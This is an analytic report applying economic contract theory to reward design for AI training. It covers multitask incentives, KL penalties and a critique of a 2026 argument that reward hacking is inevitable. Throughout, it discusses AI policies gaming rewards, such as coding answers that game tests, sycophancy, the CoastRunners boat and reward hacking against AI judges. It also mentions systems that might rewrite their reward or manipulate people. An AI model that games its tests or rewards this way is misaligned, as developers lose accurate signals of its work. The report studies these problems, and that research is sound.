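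An auto repair shop has a different problem. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from the economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, the shop pays its mechanics for completed repairs, and they mislead customers about what their cars need. Completed repairs are easy to count, whereas the reliability of a diagnosis is not. If needed repairs are worth 1 and unneeded ones nothing, v = (1, 0) and m = (1, 1). The share captured is again 50 percent, but now the best b is 0.5, because the shop would otherwise pay for too much useless work. If an unneeded repair costs the shop half as much in reputation as a needed one brings in, the best b falls to 0.25 and the share to 10 percent. If it costs as much, the shop should pay nothing per repair. (All these figures are calculations added here.)

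Holmström interprets the Wells Fargo scandal the same way. The bank set its branch managers steep sales targets, and some opened accounts for customers without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million. It later paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more.

Distortion depends on how effort changes the measure and the value, not on how closely the two correlate. Across many repair shops, completed repairs and value to customers may correlate strongly because busy shops have more of both. That correlation doesn't show what a mechanic will do if paid extra per repair. Luck may also affect a measure so much that it hardly correlates with value. The measure still has no distortion if every bit of effort raises both in the right proportions.

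The two accounts also differ on noise. Noise always does damage in the regressional mechanism, but under a given contract it leaves the agent's effort unchanged and costs the principal money only because the agent dislikes risk. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports weak workplace evidence for the prediction that firms offer weaker incentives where conditions are more uncertain.

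Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism already covers the warning about correlation, since the mechanic raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Baker's model also gives the share of the possible value that the principal loses and the best payment given the distortion.

### Which measures belong in the contract

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström 1979) proved when a principal who already uses one measure can benefit from a second. Suppose that pay depends on an outcome x. Both parties can gain from a contract that also uses a signal y if and only if y carries information about the agent's action that x does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. In symbols, y is worthless exactly when the joint probability density of x and y, given action a, factors into g(x, y)·h(x, a). The action then affects only h, which does not depend on y, so anyone who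 knows x learns nothing more about the action from y.

In Holmström's example, a repairman maintains a machine, some of whose parts are outside his control, and earns more the longer it runs. Knowing which part failed improves the contract, because for the same running time he should earn more if the failure was not in a part he looks after. By contrast, if a driver's care affects whether an accident happens but not how bad it is, the size of the damage gives an insurer no further information about his care. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge him a fixed deductible and cover the rest.

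The principle implies that any informative signal, however noisy, is worth using if collecting and using it costs nothing. Distrust of proxies does not imply this. The signal may even concern something the agent cannot influence. A coding model cannot control how hard a problem is, but its test score is better evidence about its work if the designer also knows the difficulty.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard the principle as the most robust result in the theory of hidden action. It is less secure for reward design. The principle is valuable because it spares the agent risk, and Holmström assumed a risk-averse agent because the hidden-action problem can be avoided with a risk-neutral one. He also noted that an informative signal may not help if the contract is restricted to a particular form, such as a linear one. And the principle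 does not indicate how much a signal is worth, so even a small cost of collecting it could outweigh the gain.

The 1979 model also has only one kind of effort. When there are several, using an informative measure to set pay can do harm. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström gives the example of oil executives, whose pay rises and falls with the price of oil. Taking the oil price out of their pay would remove a good deal of luck, but it would also distort their investment decisions. The teacher's test scores are informative too, yet with c₁₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2 the school should ignore them.

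### Dividing the work

If two tasks compete for one agent's effort, the principal can give them to different agents. In the case where the school should pay nothing for test scores, a second teacher might take over thinking skills at the unpaid level. The school could then pay the first teacher 0.50 per unit of basic skills and gain 0.25, minus the cost of the second teacher (my calculation).

Holmström and Milgrom show that how the principal groups tasks matters even when the workers are identical. In their model, the principal divides many small tasks between two workers who care only about their total effort. Each worker must earn the same on every task, after adjusting for how sensitive its measure is, because he would otherwise drop the tasks that pay less. One badly measured task therefore weakens the incentives for all the others in the same job. The best division gives one worker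 the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives and less work, and gives the other the easiest, with strong incentives. Two workers should not share responsibility for a task, because both would then bear the risk in its measurement.

The paper describes this as a first pass that exaggerates how freely an employer can group tasks, since speed and quality often belong to the same piece of work. The same problem would arise with language models. A developer could train one model to write code and another to write the documentation, but it is harder to see how she could assign an answer's accuracy and its candour to different models.

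The employer can also forbid some activities. In another part of the 1991 paper, she can allow or ban a worker's private business but cannot limit the time he spends on it. Suppose t hours of private business are worth 2√t to the worker, and each hour he spends on the employer's task is worth 1 to her (numbers invented for illustration). He does private business until another hour of it is worth no more to him than his commission. At a commission of 0.8, he spends about 1.6 hours on it, which are worth 2.5 to him, so the employer gains by allowing it and paying him a lower salary. At 0.4, he spends 6.25 hours on it, which are worth only 5 to him, so she should ban it. Poor measurement thus leads to weaker incentives, which in turn lead to stricter rules. Holmström and Milgrom explain much of bureaucracy this way.

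### Does any of this need a contract?

Steven Kerr's 1975 article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B made much the same complaint as Goodhart's law, and Holmström argues that economics goes beyond it by studying what firms can do instead. Four results support him. Neither the law nor its four mechanisms state them:

- Rewarding a measured attribute helps only if w₁/w₂ exceeds c₁₂/c₂₂, no matter how accurate the measure is.
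- A stronger reward lowers an unmeasured attribute if the two are substitutes and raises it if they are complements.
- The best reward for a perfectly measured attribute may be weak, or zero, because the designer measures something else badly.
- If different agents do the measurable and the unmeasurable work, the principal can reward the measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest.

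A sceptic can reply that all four follow from optimising any linear proxy under constraints. If the teacher is replaced with a procedure that maximises b·t₁ minus a curved penalty, the equation for t₂ is the same, even though the procedure involves no wages, contracts or tiredness. The cos² rule is ordinary geometry, closely related to the angle between rewards that Karwowski and colleagues use to decide when to stop training. Holmström and Milgrom themselves call their results "variations on the general theme of second best", the broader theory of what to do when prices cannot guide every choice. In an example they borrow from that theory, a government subsidises fire extinguishers because insured homeowners have too little reason to prevent fires.

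The sceptic is right about the algebra, though not about the informativeness principle, which needs a risk-averse agent. But second-best theory is also economics, so tracing the algebra to it does little to show that Goodhart's law was enough. The procedure that replaces the teacher must also weigh a reward against a cost, and that cost must include a cross-term. Without one, the unmeasured attribute doesn't change, and the second, third and fourth results no longer hold. For a teacher, the cross-term, c₁₂, comes from the limited hours in a school day. A designer who wants to use these results has to find out what, if anything, produces a cross-term when she trains a policy.

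## Which of those predictions survive when the agent is a policy in training?

Economists assume that a worker has interests of his own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield nevertheless call a system weakly strategic if it pursues a flawed reward at its designer's expense. A strongly strategic system might also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

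The CoastRunners agent is weakly strategic in this sense, because it scored points at the expense of the race without needing a plan against OpenAI. But the multitask model assumes more than a conflict over goals. The teacher neglects thinking skills because effort is also a burden to him and the two kinds of effort compete. Economists usually assume too that a worker dislikes risk, can refuse the job and has a limit on how much he can lose. A policy in training may have nothing that corresponds to any of these assumptions about effort, risk, refusal or loss.

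### Effort, risk, refusal and liability

In the standard model, which *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, each action takes effort, and an unpaid agent picks the one that takes the least. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes this as cutting corners, but traces AI misalignment to people's difficulty in communicating their goals in full and to contradictory goals that a system may inherit. A language model lacks the standard agent's reason to cut corners, because it doesn't get tired and its developer pays for the electricity.

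Scarcity could have the same effect as tiredness. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) assumes that an AI agent divides a fixed capacity between doing useful work and raising a proxy score, so that more of one means less of the other. A cap on answer length might force a similar choice on a language model.

Risk aversion has no direct counterpart, because the training objective is average reward. If a rater would score the same answer differently on different days, only the average score affects which policy is best. (A reward model's consistent errors do affect this, since the policy can move towards the answers the model overrates.) Without risk aversion, the risk term drops out of the multitask formula and both rewards return to 1, so a noisy measure of thinking skills no longer calls for a weaker reward for basic skills. A designer may still have to withhold a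 reward if she can't measure the competing attribute at all.

Noise does make training harder, since each update relies on a limited sample. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a proxy reward, checked some of the answers against a better reward, and penalized those the proxy had scored too far above it. They varied how often they checked but kept the expected penalty constant by making penalties larger when checks were rarer. In the economics of deterrence, a risk-neutral agent responds equally to all such schemes, and a risk-averse one is deterred more by rare, large penalties.

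Instead, frequent mild fines produced the best answers. When Wang and colleagues checked 20 percent of answers, AI judges preferred the trained model to its starting point 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent when they checked 2 percent and 66.6 percent when they checked none. More frequent checks also bring more of the better reward into training, but checking 5 percent of answers without fines added only 1.4 points. The researchers attribute part of the pattern to a few heavily fined answers dominating each update. This estimation problem works in the opposite direction to risk aversion.

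Training algorithms already contain something like the informativeness principle. The algorithm Wang and colleagues used compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt, so an answer isn't favored just because its prompt was easy. The purpose is to make updates less noisy, rather than to protect a worker from risk, as it would be in an employment contract.

A worker can refuse a job, so his employer has to compensate him for his effort and risk. A policy can't refuse, and a salary has no counterpart in training, because adding 10 points to the reward for every answer doesn't change which answers are best. The designer also loses nothing by raising a reward, which is only a number. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts structuring and monitoring an agent's work among the costs of delegation, and a designer does bear those two costs.

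*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines limited liability as a rule that payments are never negative. This rule doesn't constrain a reward designer, who can use negative rewards or add a constant to make every reward positive. But a similar problem appears if bad behaviour can end an interaction early. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to leave. A highly disruptive answer may harm the user long afterwards, but the assistant loses nothing more once the user has left, so a larger penalty for such answers has no effect.

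If an agent is indifferent to risk and can bear any loss, economists have a simple solution: sell him the project and let him keep the returns. For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the equivalent is giving a robot the true human utility function, but designers can't write that function down. The main obstacle left in training is therefore measurement, so Baker's analysis of distortion is more relevant to AI than the trade-off between risk and incentives.

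### The KL penalty as an effort cost

The KL penalty is the closest thing to an effort cost in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the penalty's weight as a price on moving away from the reference policy. Under one further assumption, the penalty has exactly the same form as Holmström and Milgrom's effort cost. The derivation and its numbers are this report's own.

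Call the weight of the penalty k. For any given prompt, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/k).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating the reference policy on the reward, much as one updates a belief on evidence. Now suppose that each answer has several attributes, listed in q, and that in the reference policy's answers these follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix S. If the reward is b·q, the reweighted distribution is also normal, with the same covariance, and its mean has moved by

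t = Sb/k.

The KL divergence of this move is ½tᵀS⁻¹t. Multiplying it by k gives the penalty, ½tᵀ(kS⁻¹)t, which is the effort cost of a worker whose cost matrix is kS⁻¹. That worker would also choose t = Sb/k if offered the same b.

If two attributes have variances of 1 and correlation ρ under the reference policy, the ratio c₁₂/c₂₂ from the multitask model equals −ρ. The correlation therefore supplies the cross-term that the multitask results need. A negative correlation acts like substitution in a worker's costs, and a positive one acts like complementarity. For example, if accurate answers tend to be less candid before training, rewarding accuracy will make answers less candid.

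Suppose the designer values the two attributes at 1 and 2 but can reward only the first. The reward moves the first by b/k and the second by ρb/k, so true value changes by (1 + 2ρ)b/k, which is positive only if ρ is above −0.5. When ρ is −0.4, the designer gains 0.2 for each unit of b/k, and when ρ is −0.6, she loses 0.2.

She can estimate ρ before training by sampling several answers to the same prompt from the reference policy and having people rate them on both attributes. The answers must share a prompt because the penalty applies to each prompt separately. Easy questions may get answers that are both accurate and candid, while hard questions get answers that are neither. The correlation across prompts would then be positive even if, on every question, the more accurate answers tend to be less candid.

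This prediction is usable, but it doesn't need economics. The quantity 1 + 2ρ is the covariance between the rewarded attribute and true value in the reference policy's answers. Requiring it to be positive is the same as requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which is how *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy.

The same is true when there are several measures. Suppose a designer values passing tests, readability and security equally but can't measure security. Each attribute has a variance of 1, security has a correlation of −0.5 with passing tests and 0.5 with readability, and the two measured attributes are uncorrelated. She should reward readability three times as strongly as passing tests, which gains about 12 percent more true value than equal rewards for the same KL divergence. An ordinary regression of overall quality on the two measures gives the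 same weights.

### How strong should the reward be?

Only the ratio b/k affects the policy in this calculation, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. With a single measured attribute, weakening the incentive is therefore the same as optimising the proxy less hard.

The designer also can't use the calculation to choose how strong the reward should be. The school in the multitask model had a best bonus because it had to compensate the teacher for his effort and risk, but the designer doesn't compensate the policy for the KL penalty. Her gain is linear in b/k, so she should make the reward as strong as possible when ρ is −0.4 and give no reward when it is −0.6.

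*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* reaches a similar all-or-nothing conclusion without assuming normal distributions. In its model, the designer knows what the user wants and can choose any reward between 0 and a bound B. She does best by giving B to every answer whose quality is above the resulting policy's average and 0 to every answer below it.

In the paper's example, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 percent of the time and a neutral one otherwise. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With k = 1, using these values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers to 23 percent, while using rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69 percent. The designer should therefore exaggerate incentives here, whereas the best-known advice from the multitask model is to weaken them. Only B stops her from exaggerating them further,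 and the paper imposes B to limit reward hacking and treats it as a setting to tune.

Some designers do value closeness to the reference policy, because it preserves fluency. If such a designer counts each unit of KL divergence as a loss of λ, a value she has to supply herself, her best choice in the two-attribute example is b/k = (1 + 2ρ)/λ, or no reward if that is negative.

Otherwise, there is a best strength only if the problem has some curvature. Suppose ρ is −0.4, both attributes start at an average of 0, and true value is q₁ + 2q₂ − ½q₂², so the second attribute becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. True value then peaks at b/k = 1.25 and falls below its starting level once b/k exceeds 2.5.

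Rare answers can also produce a peak. Suppose a coding model gives poor answers 50 percent of the time, sound answers 49 percent of the time, and answers that game the tests 1 percent of the time. Their test scores are 0, 2 and 3 respectively. Sound answers score 2 for security, which the reward doesn't measure, and the others score 0. (These figures are invented, and the table follows from the reweighting formula.)

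| Reward strength, b/k | Average test score | Average security |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 0.50 |

At first, training mostly replaces poor answers with sound ones, so security improves along with the test score. Later, it mostly replaces sound answers with gamed ones, and security falls as the score rises. Security and the test score thus start as complements and become substitutes, so a correlation measured before training would have predicted only the early improvement. At each point, security changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the test score among the policy's current answers, so a designer would have to keep measuring this covariance during training.

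A fixed cap on KL divergence, unlike a penalty, can force a tradeoff even between unrelated attributes. Kwa and colleagues sketch a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it gives answers with extreme scores, and how extreme those scores are. Under a cap, the policy can make those scores more extreme only by giving such answers less often or lowering quality. Once the average reward is high, the policy gains much more by giving up quality.

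### Training without a penalty

The match between KL penalties and effort costs assumes that training includes a penalty and reaches the best policy under it. Both assumptions often fail. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes removing the penalty as common practice and states that doing so did not lead to over-optimisation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms only approximate the penalised objective.

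The weight of the penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against an AI judge that scored answers without reasoning first. It compared four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, with no penalty and found similar reward hacking in every case. In the normal-distribution calculation, by contrast, raising k a hundredfold would cut every attribute's movement to a hundredth of its original size.

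Even without a penalty, a policy tends to stay near its starting point during training. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient methods, which reweight answers the policy already gives, lead to the reward-maximising policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. This tendency is weaker than an effort cost, because closeness to the start matters only among policies that earn the maximum reward.

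Stopping early can do more. Suppose every training step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After T steps without a penalty, the policy is exactly the one that would be optimal under a penalty of weight 1/(ηT) (again a calculation added here). Real algorithms depart from this model because they are slow to reinforce answers that the policy rarely samples, and because changing a network's weights to improve one answer affects its answers to other prompts. The correlations in the reference policy are therefore only a first guess at what training will trade off.

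*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides evidence that the training path matters as well as the optimum. Developers sometimes reset the reference policy to the current one and continue training. In theory, n such rounds have the same optimum as one round with the penalty for diverging from the reference policy divided by n. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's scores agreed with this, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. A contract model that describes only the optimum would not predict this difference.

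Unlike an employer, who largely has to accept a worker's costs, the designer can change the trade-offs between attributes, because she chooses the penalty and the reference policy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a penalty that applies to changes in the total share of bad answers but not to changes in the mix within the good and bad groups. *Correlated Proxies* recommends penalising changes in which states and actions the policy visits, using chi-squared divergence instead of KL. A designer might also fine-tune the reference policy until its more accurate answers are also its more candid ones.

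### Rewards that leave attributes out

With normally distributed attributes, an omitted attribute suffers only if it is negatively correlated with the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a bleaker result from different assumptions. In its model, a person gives a robot a fixed reward that depends on only some of the attributes of the world that the person values. Resources are limited, so the robot can't raise every attribute indefinitely. It keeps changing the world to increase its reward, which either reaches the maximum that resources allow or, if there is no maximum, grows without limit.

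If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still take a little from an omitted attribute to raise a rewarded one. This may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very bad. But the main theorem shows that for any level of utility, however low, the person ends up at or below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

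This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing marginal utility, rising opportunity cost and some technical conditions are together enough to ensure this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100, and suppose none can fall below 0. Suppose also that they start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16 (this report chose the starting values). Rewarding only the sum of revenue and engagement might first move the system to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. The system ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0,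 for a total of 14.1.

A policy whose training stops early may never get near the extreme optimisation that the theorem describes. The theorem also requires attributes to compete for resources, whereas the normal-distribution calculation puts no limit on their total. In that calculation, if the attributes are uncorrelated, the omitted one doesn't change however hard the designer optimises. Two attributes can also be positively correlated in ordinary answers and still compete once answers approach the limit of what the model can do. The correlations are therefore a better guide than the theorem to the early stages of optimisation.

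Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain for the person. They admit this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The other is to let the person change the reward or switch the robot off at regular intervals. On its own, this guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward, so the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

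If the robot never wastes resources in this way, the person can do better by rewarding, at each stage, the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from raising an attribute divided by how much of the resource limit the increase uses up. As long as the robot moves slowly enough for her to keep up, utility is guaranteed to keep rising until all the rewarded attributes and the most sensitive omitted one are equally sensitive. Combining both remedies, by rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes together, leads to the best possible state.

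Goodhart's law doesn't imply this advice about what to reward and when to change it, but little of it is specific to contract theory. The robot has no effort cost, no aversion to risk and no option to refuse, and sensitivity is the ordinary economic principle of spending a budget where it does the most good.

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) adds limits on what an AI model can do. The model has a computation budget, and its outputs have several dimensions. Further constraints tie the dimensions together, as when a model can't avoid hallucinations without getting worse in other ways. The paper compares these constraints to Holmström and Milgrom's substitutes and complements. The designer can reward only coarse features that mix several dimensions, so there are outputs the model can produce that no reward will elicit.

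Suppose a designer wants a reading list divided evenly between two subfields but can reward only relevance to the field as a whole (an example added here). If papers from one subfield score 1 each and papers from the other score 0.9, the best-scoring list contains only the first subfield. A stronger reward doesn't change this, and a larger budget only makes the list longer. But if the model can't find papers in the first subfield without finding at least as many in the second, the best-scoring list is evenly divided.

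Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan show that giving copies of a model different rewards and combining their outputs can overcome some of these limits. They illustrate this with GPT-5.4 and two smaller models on a toy task of compiling references. The approach resembles Holmström and Milgrom's advice to divide tasks between workers, and it suits outputs that are easy to merge, such as lists. But the rewards are implicit in prompts to models that were already trained, so the result applies to a policy in training only by analogy.

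## Does the 2026 argument that reward hacking is inevitable yield computable predictions?

Wang and Huang, in a March 2026 preprint, make the most explicit claim that contract theory gives AI designers exact predictions. They argue that any policy optimised under a limited evaluation will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out, whatever the training method. If they are also right that a designer can compute in advance which attributes will suffer, contract theory clearly adds something, because Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms offer no such calculation. Nobody appears to have published a reply or correction by October 2026, so the checks below are this report's own calculations.

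### Five axioms and a set of weights

Wang and Huang start from five axioms, which they think nobody working on alignment could deny:

- An output has at least two attributes that matter.
- The evaluation reduces them to fewer numbers than there are attributes.
- The policy responds to the evaluation.
- The policy has a limited budget of effort to divide among the attributes.
- Each tool a policy can use adds at least one attribute, and so does some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools.

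These axioms don't yet determine how a policy spends its budget, so the paper adds a formula. Suppose attribute i is worth wᵢ to the designer, and the reward pays rᵢ for it if it is measured. The policy then behaves as if it cared about each attribute with an effective weight of

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the attribute is measured,

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it is not.

Here λ, the alignment gap, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the evaluation drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's goals, which the policy has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang offer the formula as an as-if model and make no claim about what happens inside the policy. Effort on each attribute has diminishing returns, so the policy spreads its budget until a little more effort would earn the same weighted return on every attribute.

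Proposition 1 states that the policy puts less effort into every unmeasured attribute than the first-best, that its allocation therefore differs from the first-best, and that the designer loses value. The proof uses the ratio of each attribute's effective weight to its true weight. This ratio is exactly 1 − λ for an unmeasured attribute and higher for a measured one, because the reward adds a positive amount to the measured attribute's weight. Since the effort budget is fixed, some attributes can gain effort only if others lose it, and the unmeasured attributes lose it because they have the lowest ratio.

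This reasoning is sound as long as the best plan gives every attribute some effort. Otherwise, the loss is not inevitable even within the model. Suppose effort e produces quality ln(1 + e), the budget is 1, and two attributes are worth 10 and 1, with only the first measured. If the whole budget goes to the first attribute, the last bit of effort on it is worth 5 per unit, while the first bit on the second would be worth only 1 per unit. The designer would therefore spend the whole budget on the first attribute, and the policy does the same whatever the reward.

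The paper's main tool is the distortion index, D, which is the ratio of effective to true weight:

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a measured attribute, and 1 − λ for an unmeasured one.

Wang and Huang claim that if all attributes are equally easy to produce, the policy puts more effort into attributes with a higher D. They also claim that it over-invests in a measured attribute when D is above 1 and under-invests when D is below 1.

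### Reading a reward model

The proposal for computing D is new and good. To use Holmström and Milgrom's formulas or Baker's, an employer must know how each kind of effort changes the measure, which she can seldom observe. A school, for example, can't inspect a test to find out how much an extra hour of drill will raise the scores. But a reward model is a mathematical function that its developer can differentiate. Wang and Huang suggest that she list the attributes, estimate their true weights from experts or users, and get the reward weights from the gradients. If she can't access the reward model's internals, she can change its inputs slightly and see how the score changes. She then ranks the attributes by D and monitors those with the highest and lowest values.

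A reward model takes in text, so calculating its derivative with respect to a quality such as candour or accuracy first requires finding that quality among the model's internal activations. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software that attempts this for open reward models. The software compares contrasting answers to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, then moves the activations along that direction and records how the reward changes.

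In one of the two models that Nadaf tested, a step towards agreement raised the reward by 1.00 and a step towards helpfulness by 0.85. A designer who values agreement less than helpfulness would get a higher D for agreement, and should therefore expect sycophancy. But when Nadaf gave the same reward model pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, it scored the sycophantic ones much lower. There were only two such pairs, so the conflict may mean little, but it isn't obvious whether a designer should enter the internal reading or the behavioural result as r.

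Nadaf's main result is another reason for caution. The reward is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so each contribution is easy to compute. But these contributions did not predict which components mattered when Nadaf swapped their activity between a better and a worse answer. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, each calculated from three pairs of answers. Components aren't attributes, so this doesn't refute Wang and Huang's proposal, but it does suggest that calculus alone isn't enough to interpret a reward model.

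The software includes a "distortion index" based on Wang and Huang's paper, though it is not D. It scores how well a set of test questions covers each attribute. Nadaf proposes an experiment to validate it: deliberately leave one attribute out of the evaluation, check that the index identifies the gap, then train a policy against the reward model and see whether that attribute degrades. Nadaf has not yet run the experiment, and outsiders couldn't run it on the proprietary reward models that leading developers use, because they can't see the weights.

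### The wrong threshold

Even with perfect estimates of r and w, a designer can't rely on D as the paper uses it. For example, suppose quality is the square root of effort and λ is 0.5. The policy's effort on each attribute is then proportional to the square of its effective weight. Suppose also that there are three attributes, each with a true weight of 1, that their reward weights are 9, 1.5 and 0, and that the budget is 3.

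| Attribute | Reward | D | Policy's effort | First-best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 5 | 2.80 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Third | none | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1 |

For the second attribute, D is above 1, so the paper predicts over-investment. But the policy gives this attribute about a sixth of the effort it should, because the reward for the first attribute is much larger and most of the effort budget goes there.

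The rule also fails in the other direction. Suppose two attributes each have a true weight of 1, the budget is 2, and the reward weights the first at 0.9 and the second at 0. D for the first is 0.95, so the paper predicts under-investment, but the policy allocates 1.57 to it, above the first-best of 1. By Proposition 1, the unmeasured attribute loses effort, and that effort can only go to the first attribute.

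Wang and Huang's proof of the rule overlooks the budget. Let μ* be what a little more budget would be worth according to the policy's effective weights, and μ⁰ what it would be worth to the designer at the first-best. These are the multipliers on the budget constraint. The policy over-invests in attribute i exactly when

Dᵢ > μ*/μ⁰.

In the three-attribute example, the ratio is about 2.99. With square-root production, the ratio is always the root mean square of the Ds, weighted by the squares of the true weights, and an attribute gets too much effort if its D is above this average. The attribute with the highest D therefore always gets too much effort, and the one with the lowest always gets too little. To predict the direction for the attributes in between, the designer needs the weight of every attribute, including any she hasn't thought of.

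Comparing D with 1 also makes the prediction depend on the reward's units, which are arbitrary. Better and worse answers typically differed by 4 to 10 points in one of Nadaf's reward models and by 0.02 to 0.10 in the other. A designer who computed D from such raw figures could find nearly every measured attribute over-rewarded with the first model and under-rewarded with the second.

Economists had already avoided this problem. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in measuring distortion by an angle, and treat a measure as perfectly aligned if its sensitivities are any positive multiple of the true ones. The angle is also useful here, since with square-root production the policy delivers a share of first-best value equal to the cosine of the angle between the true and effective weights. Baker's share is the cosine squared, because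 his agent also chooses how hard to work in total. In the three-attribute example, the policy's share is about 75 percent.

Part of the index can be repaired. With square-root production, the policy's effort on an attribute divided by its first-best effort is Dᵢ² times a constant that is the same for every attribute, so D correctly ranks attributes by how over- or under-supplied they are. The paper claims that D ranks them by effort itself, but this holds only if their true weights are equal. Suppose one attribute has a true weight of 1 and a reward of 2, and another has a true weight of 3 and a reward of 3. Their Ds are 1.5 and 1, but the policy puts four times as much effort into the second because its effective weight is twice as large.

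Ranking the attributes correctly doesn't require an estimate of λ, since D rises and falls with r/w. The corrected advice is to compare the weight the reward gives each attribute with the attribute's true weight, and to watch the attributes with the highest and lowest ratios. This preserves Wang and Huang's explanation of sycophancy, in which raters overvalue pleasant answers relative to accurate ones. Their explanation of needlessly long answers fits less well, because a designer who prefers short answers gives length a negative weight, and the model requires every true weight to be positive. D also can't describe an attribute with no value, such as the targets that the CoastRunners boat kept hitting, because that would mean dividing by zero. The angle can handle both negative and zero weights.

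### Do more tools make it worse?

The paper's second proposition concerns policies that use tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. If pairs of tools interact, the number of attributes grows with the square of the number of tools. Each attribute takes resources to evaluate, and Wang and Huang expect evaluation budgets to grow more slowly than the number of attributes. The share of attributes evaluated therefore falls towards zero, and they conclude that reward hacking gets worse without bound.

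The assumptions imply that coverage falls as the number of tools grows. Suppose one pair of tools in ten adds an attribute and the designer evaluates one attribute per tool. She covers 51 percent of attributes with 20 tools, 17 percent with 100, and 2 percent with 1,000. The step from lower coverage to worse distortion is weak. Wang and Huang say it follows from Proposition 1, but that proposition shows only that some distortion exists at any incomplete coverage, not that distortion grows as coverage shrinks.

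In general it doesn't. Suppose production is still square-root, all true weights are 1, and the reward puts a weight of 3 on each of two attributes. The table shows the share of first-best value that the designer loses as the total number of attributes rises. The last column is for a policy driven only by the reward (λ = 1), a case the paper excludes.

| Attributes | Share measured | Loss, λ = 0.5 | Loss, λ = 1 |
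|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| 100 | 2% | 7% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 99% |

With λ at 0.5, the loss nearly disappears as coverage falls, because the policy still gives each unmeasured attribute half its true weight, and thousands of these small weights together outweigh two rewarded attributes. Wang and Huang define alignment loss as the absolute loss, which is also smaller with 10,000 attributes than with 10.

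The loss doesn't always fall, however. When the reward weights every measured attribute equally and all true weights are equal, the loss depends only on the share of attributes that the reward covers. It is zero at full coverage, rises to a peak at 20 percent coverage in this example, and then approaches zero as coverage does. In the example with tools, the designer loses 14 percent of the value with 20 tools, 20 percent with 100 and 7 percent with 1,000.

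For a policy driven almost entirely by reward, with λ = 0.99, the worst point comes much later, when the reward covers about a third of one percent of the attributes. Wang and Huang's prediction that the same model will neglect more when it has more tools could therefore be right over any realistic range. A designer needs an estimate of λ to know whether to expect this. The paper defines λ by comparing a policy's behaviour with and without evaluation, so she can't estimate it until she has a policy to observe.

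The case of λ = 1 is essentially that of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, in which nothing stops the robot from using up the omitted attributes. Wang and Huang's survey of earlier work doesn't mention that paper. Their policy partly shares the designer's goals, which makes it a more plausible description of a language model that has learned from human examples but also removes the mechanism that could make the loss severe.

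Wang and Huang call two remedies, covering more attributes and narrowing the alignment gap, complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. They recommend that developers pursue both together, but they support the claim with an intuition rather than a proof. Their formula implies the opposite, because it makes narrowing the gap more valuable when coverage is poor, which would make the remedies substitutes. In the model, a policy with no gap allocates its effort perfectly, so extra coverage is worth nothing.

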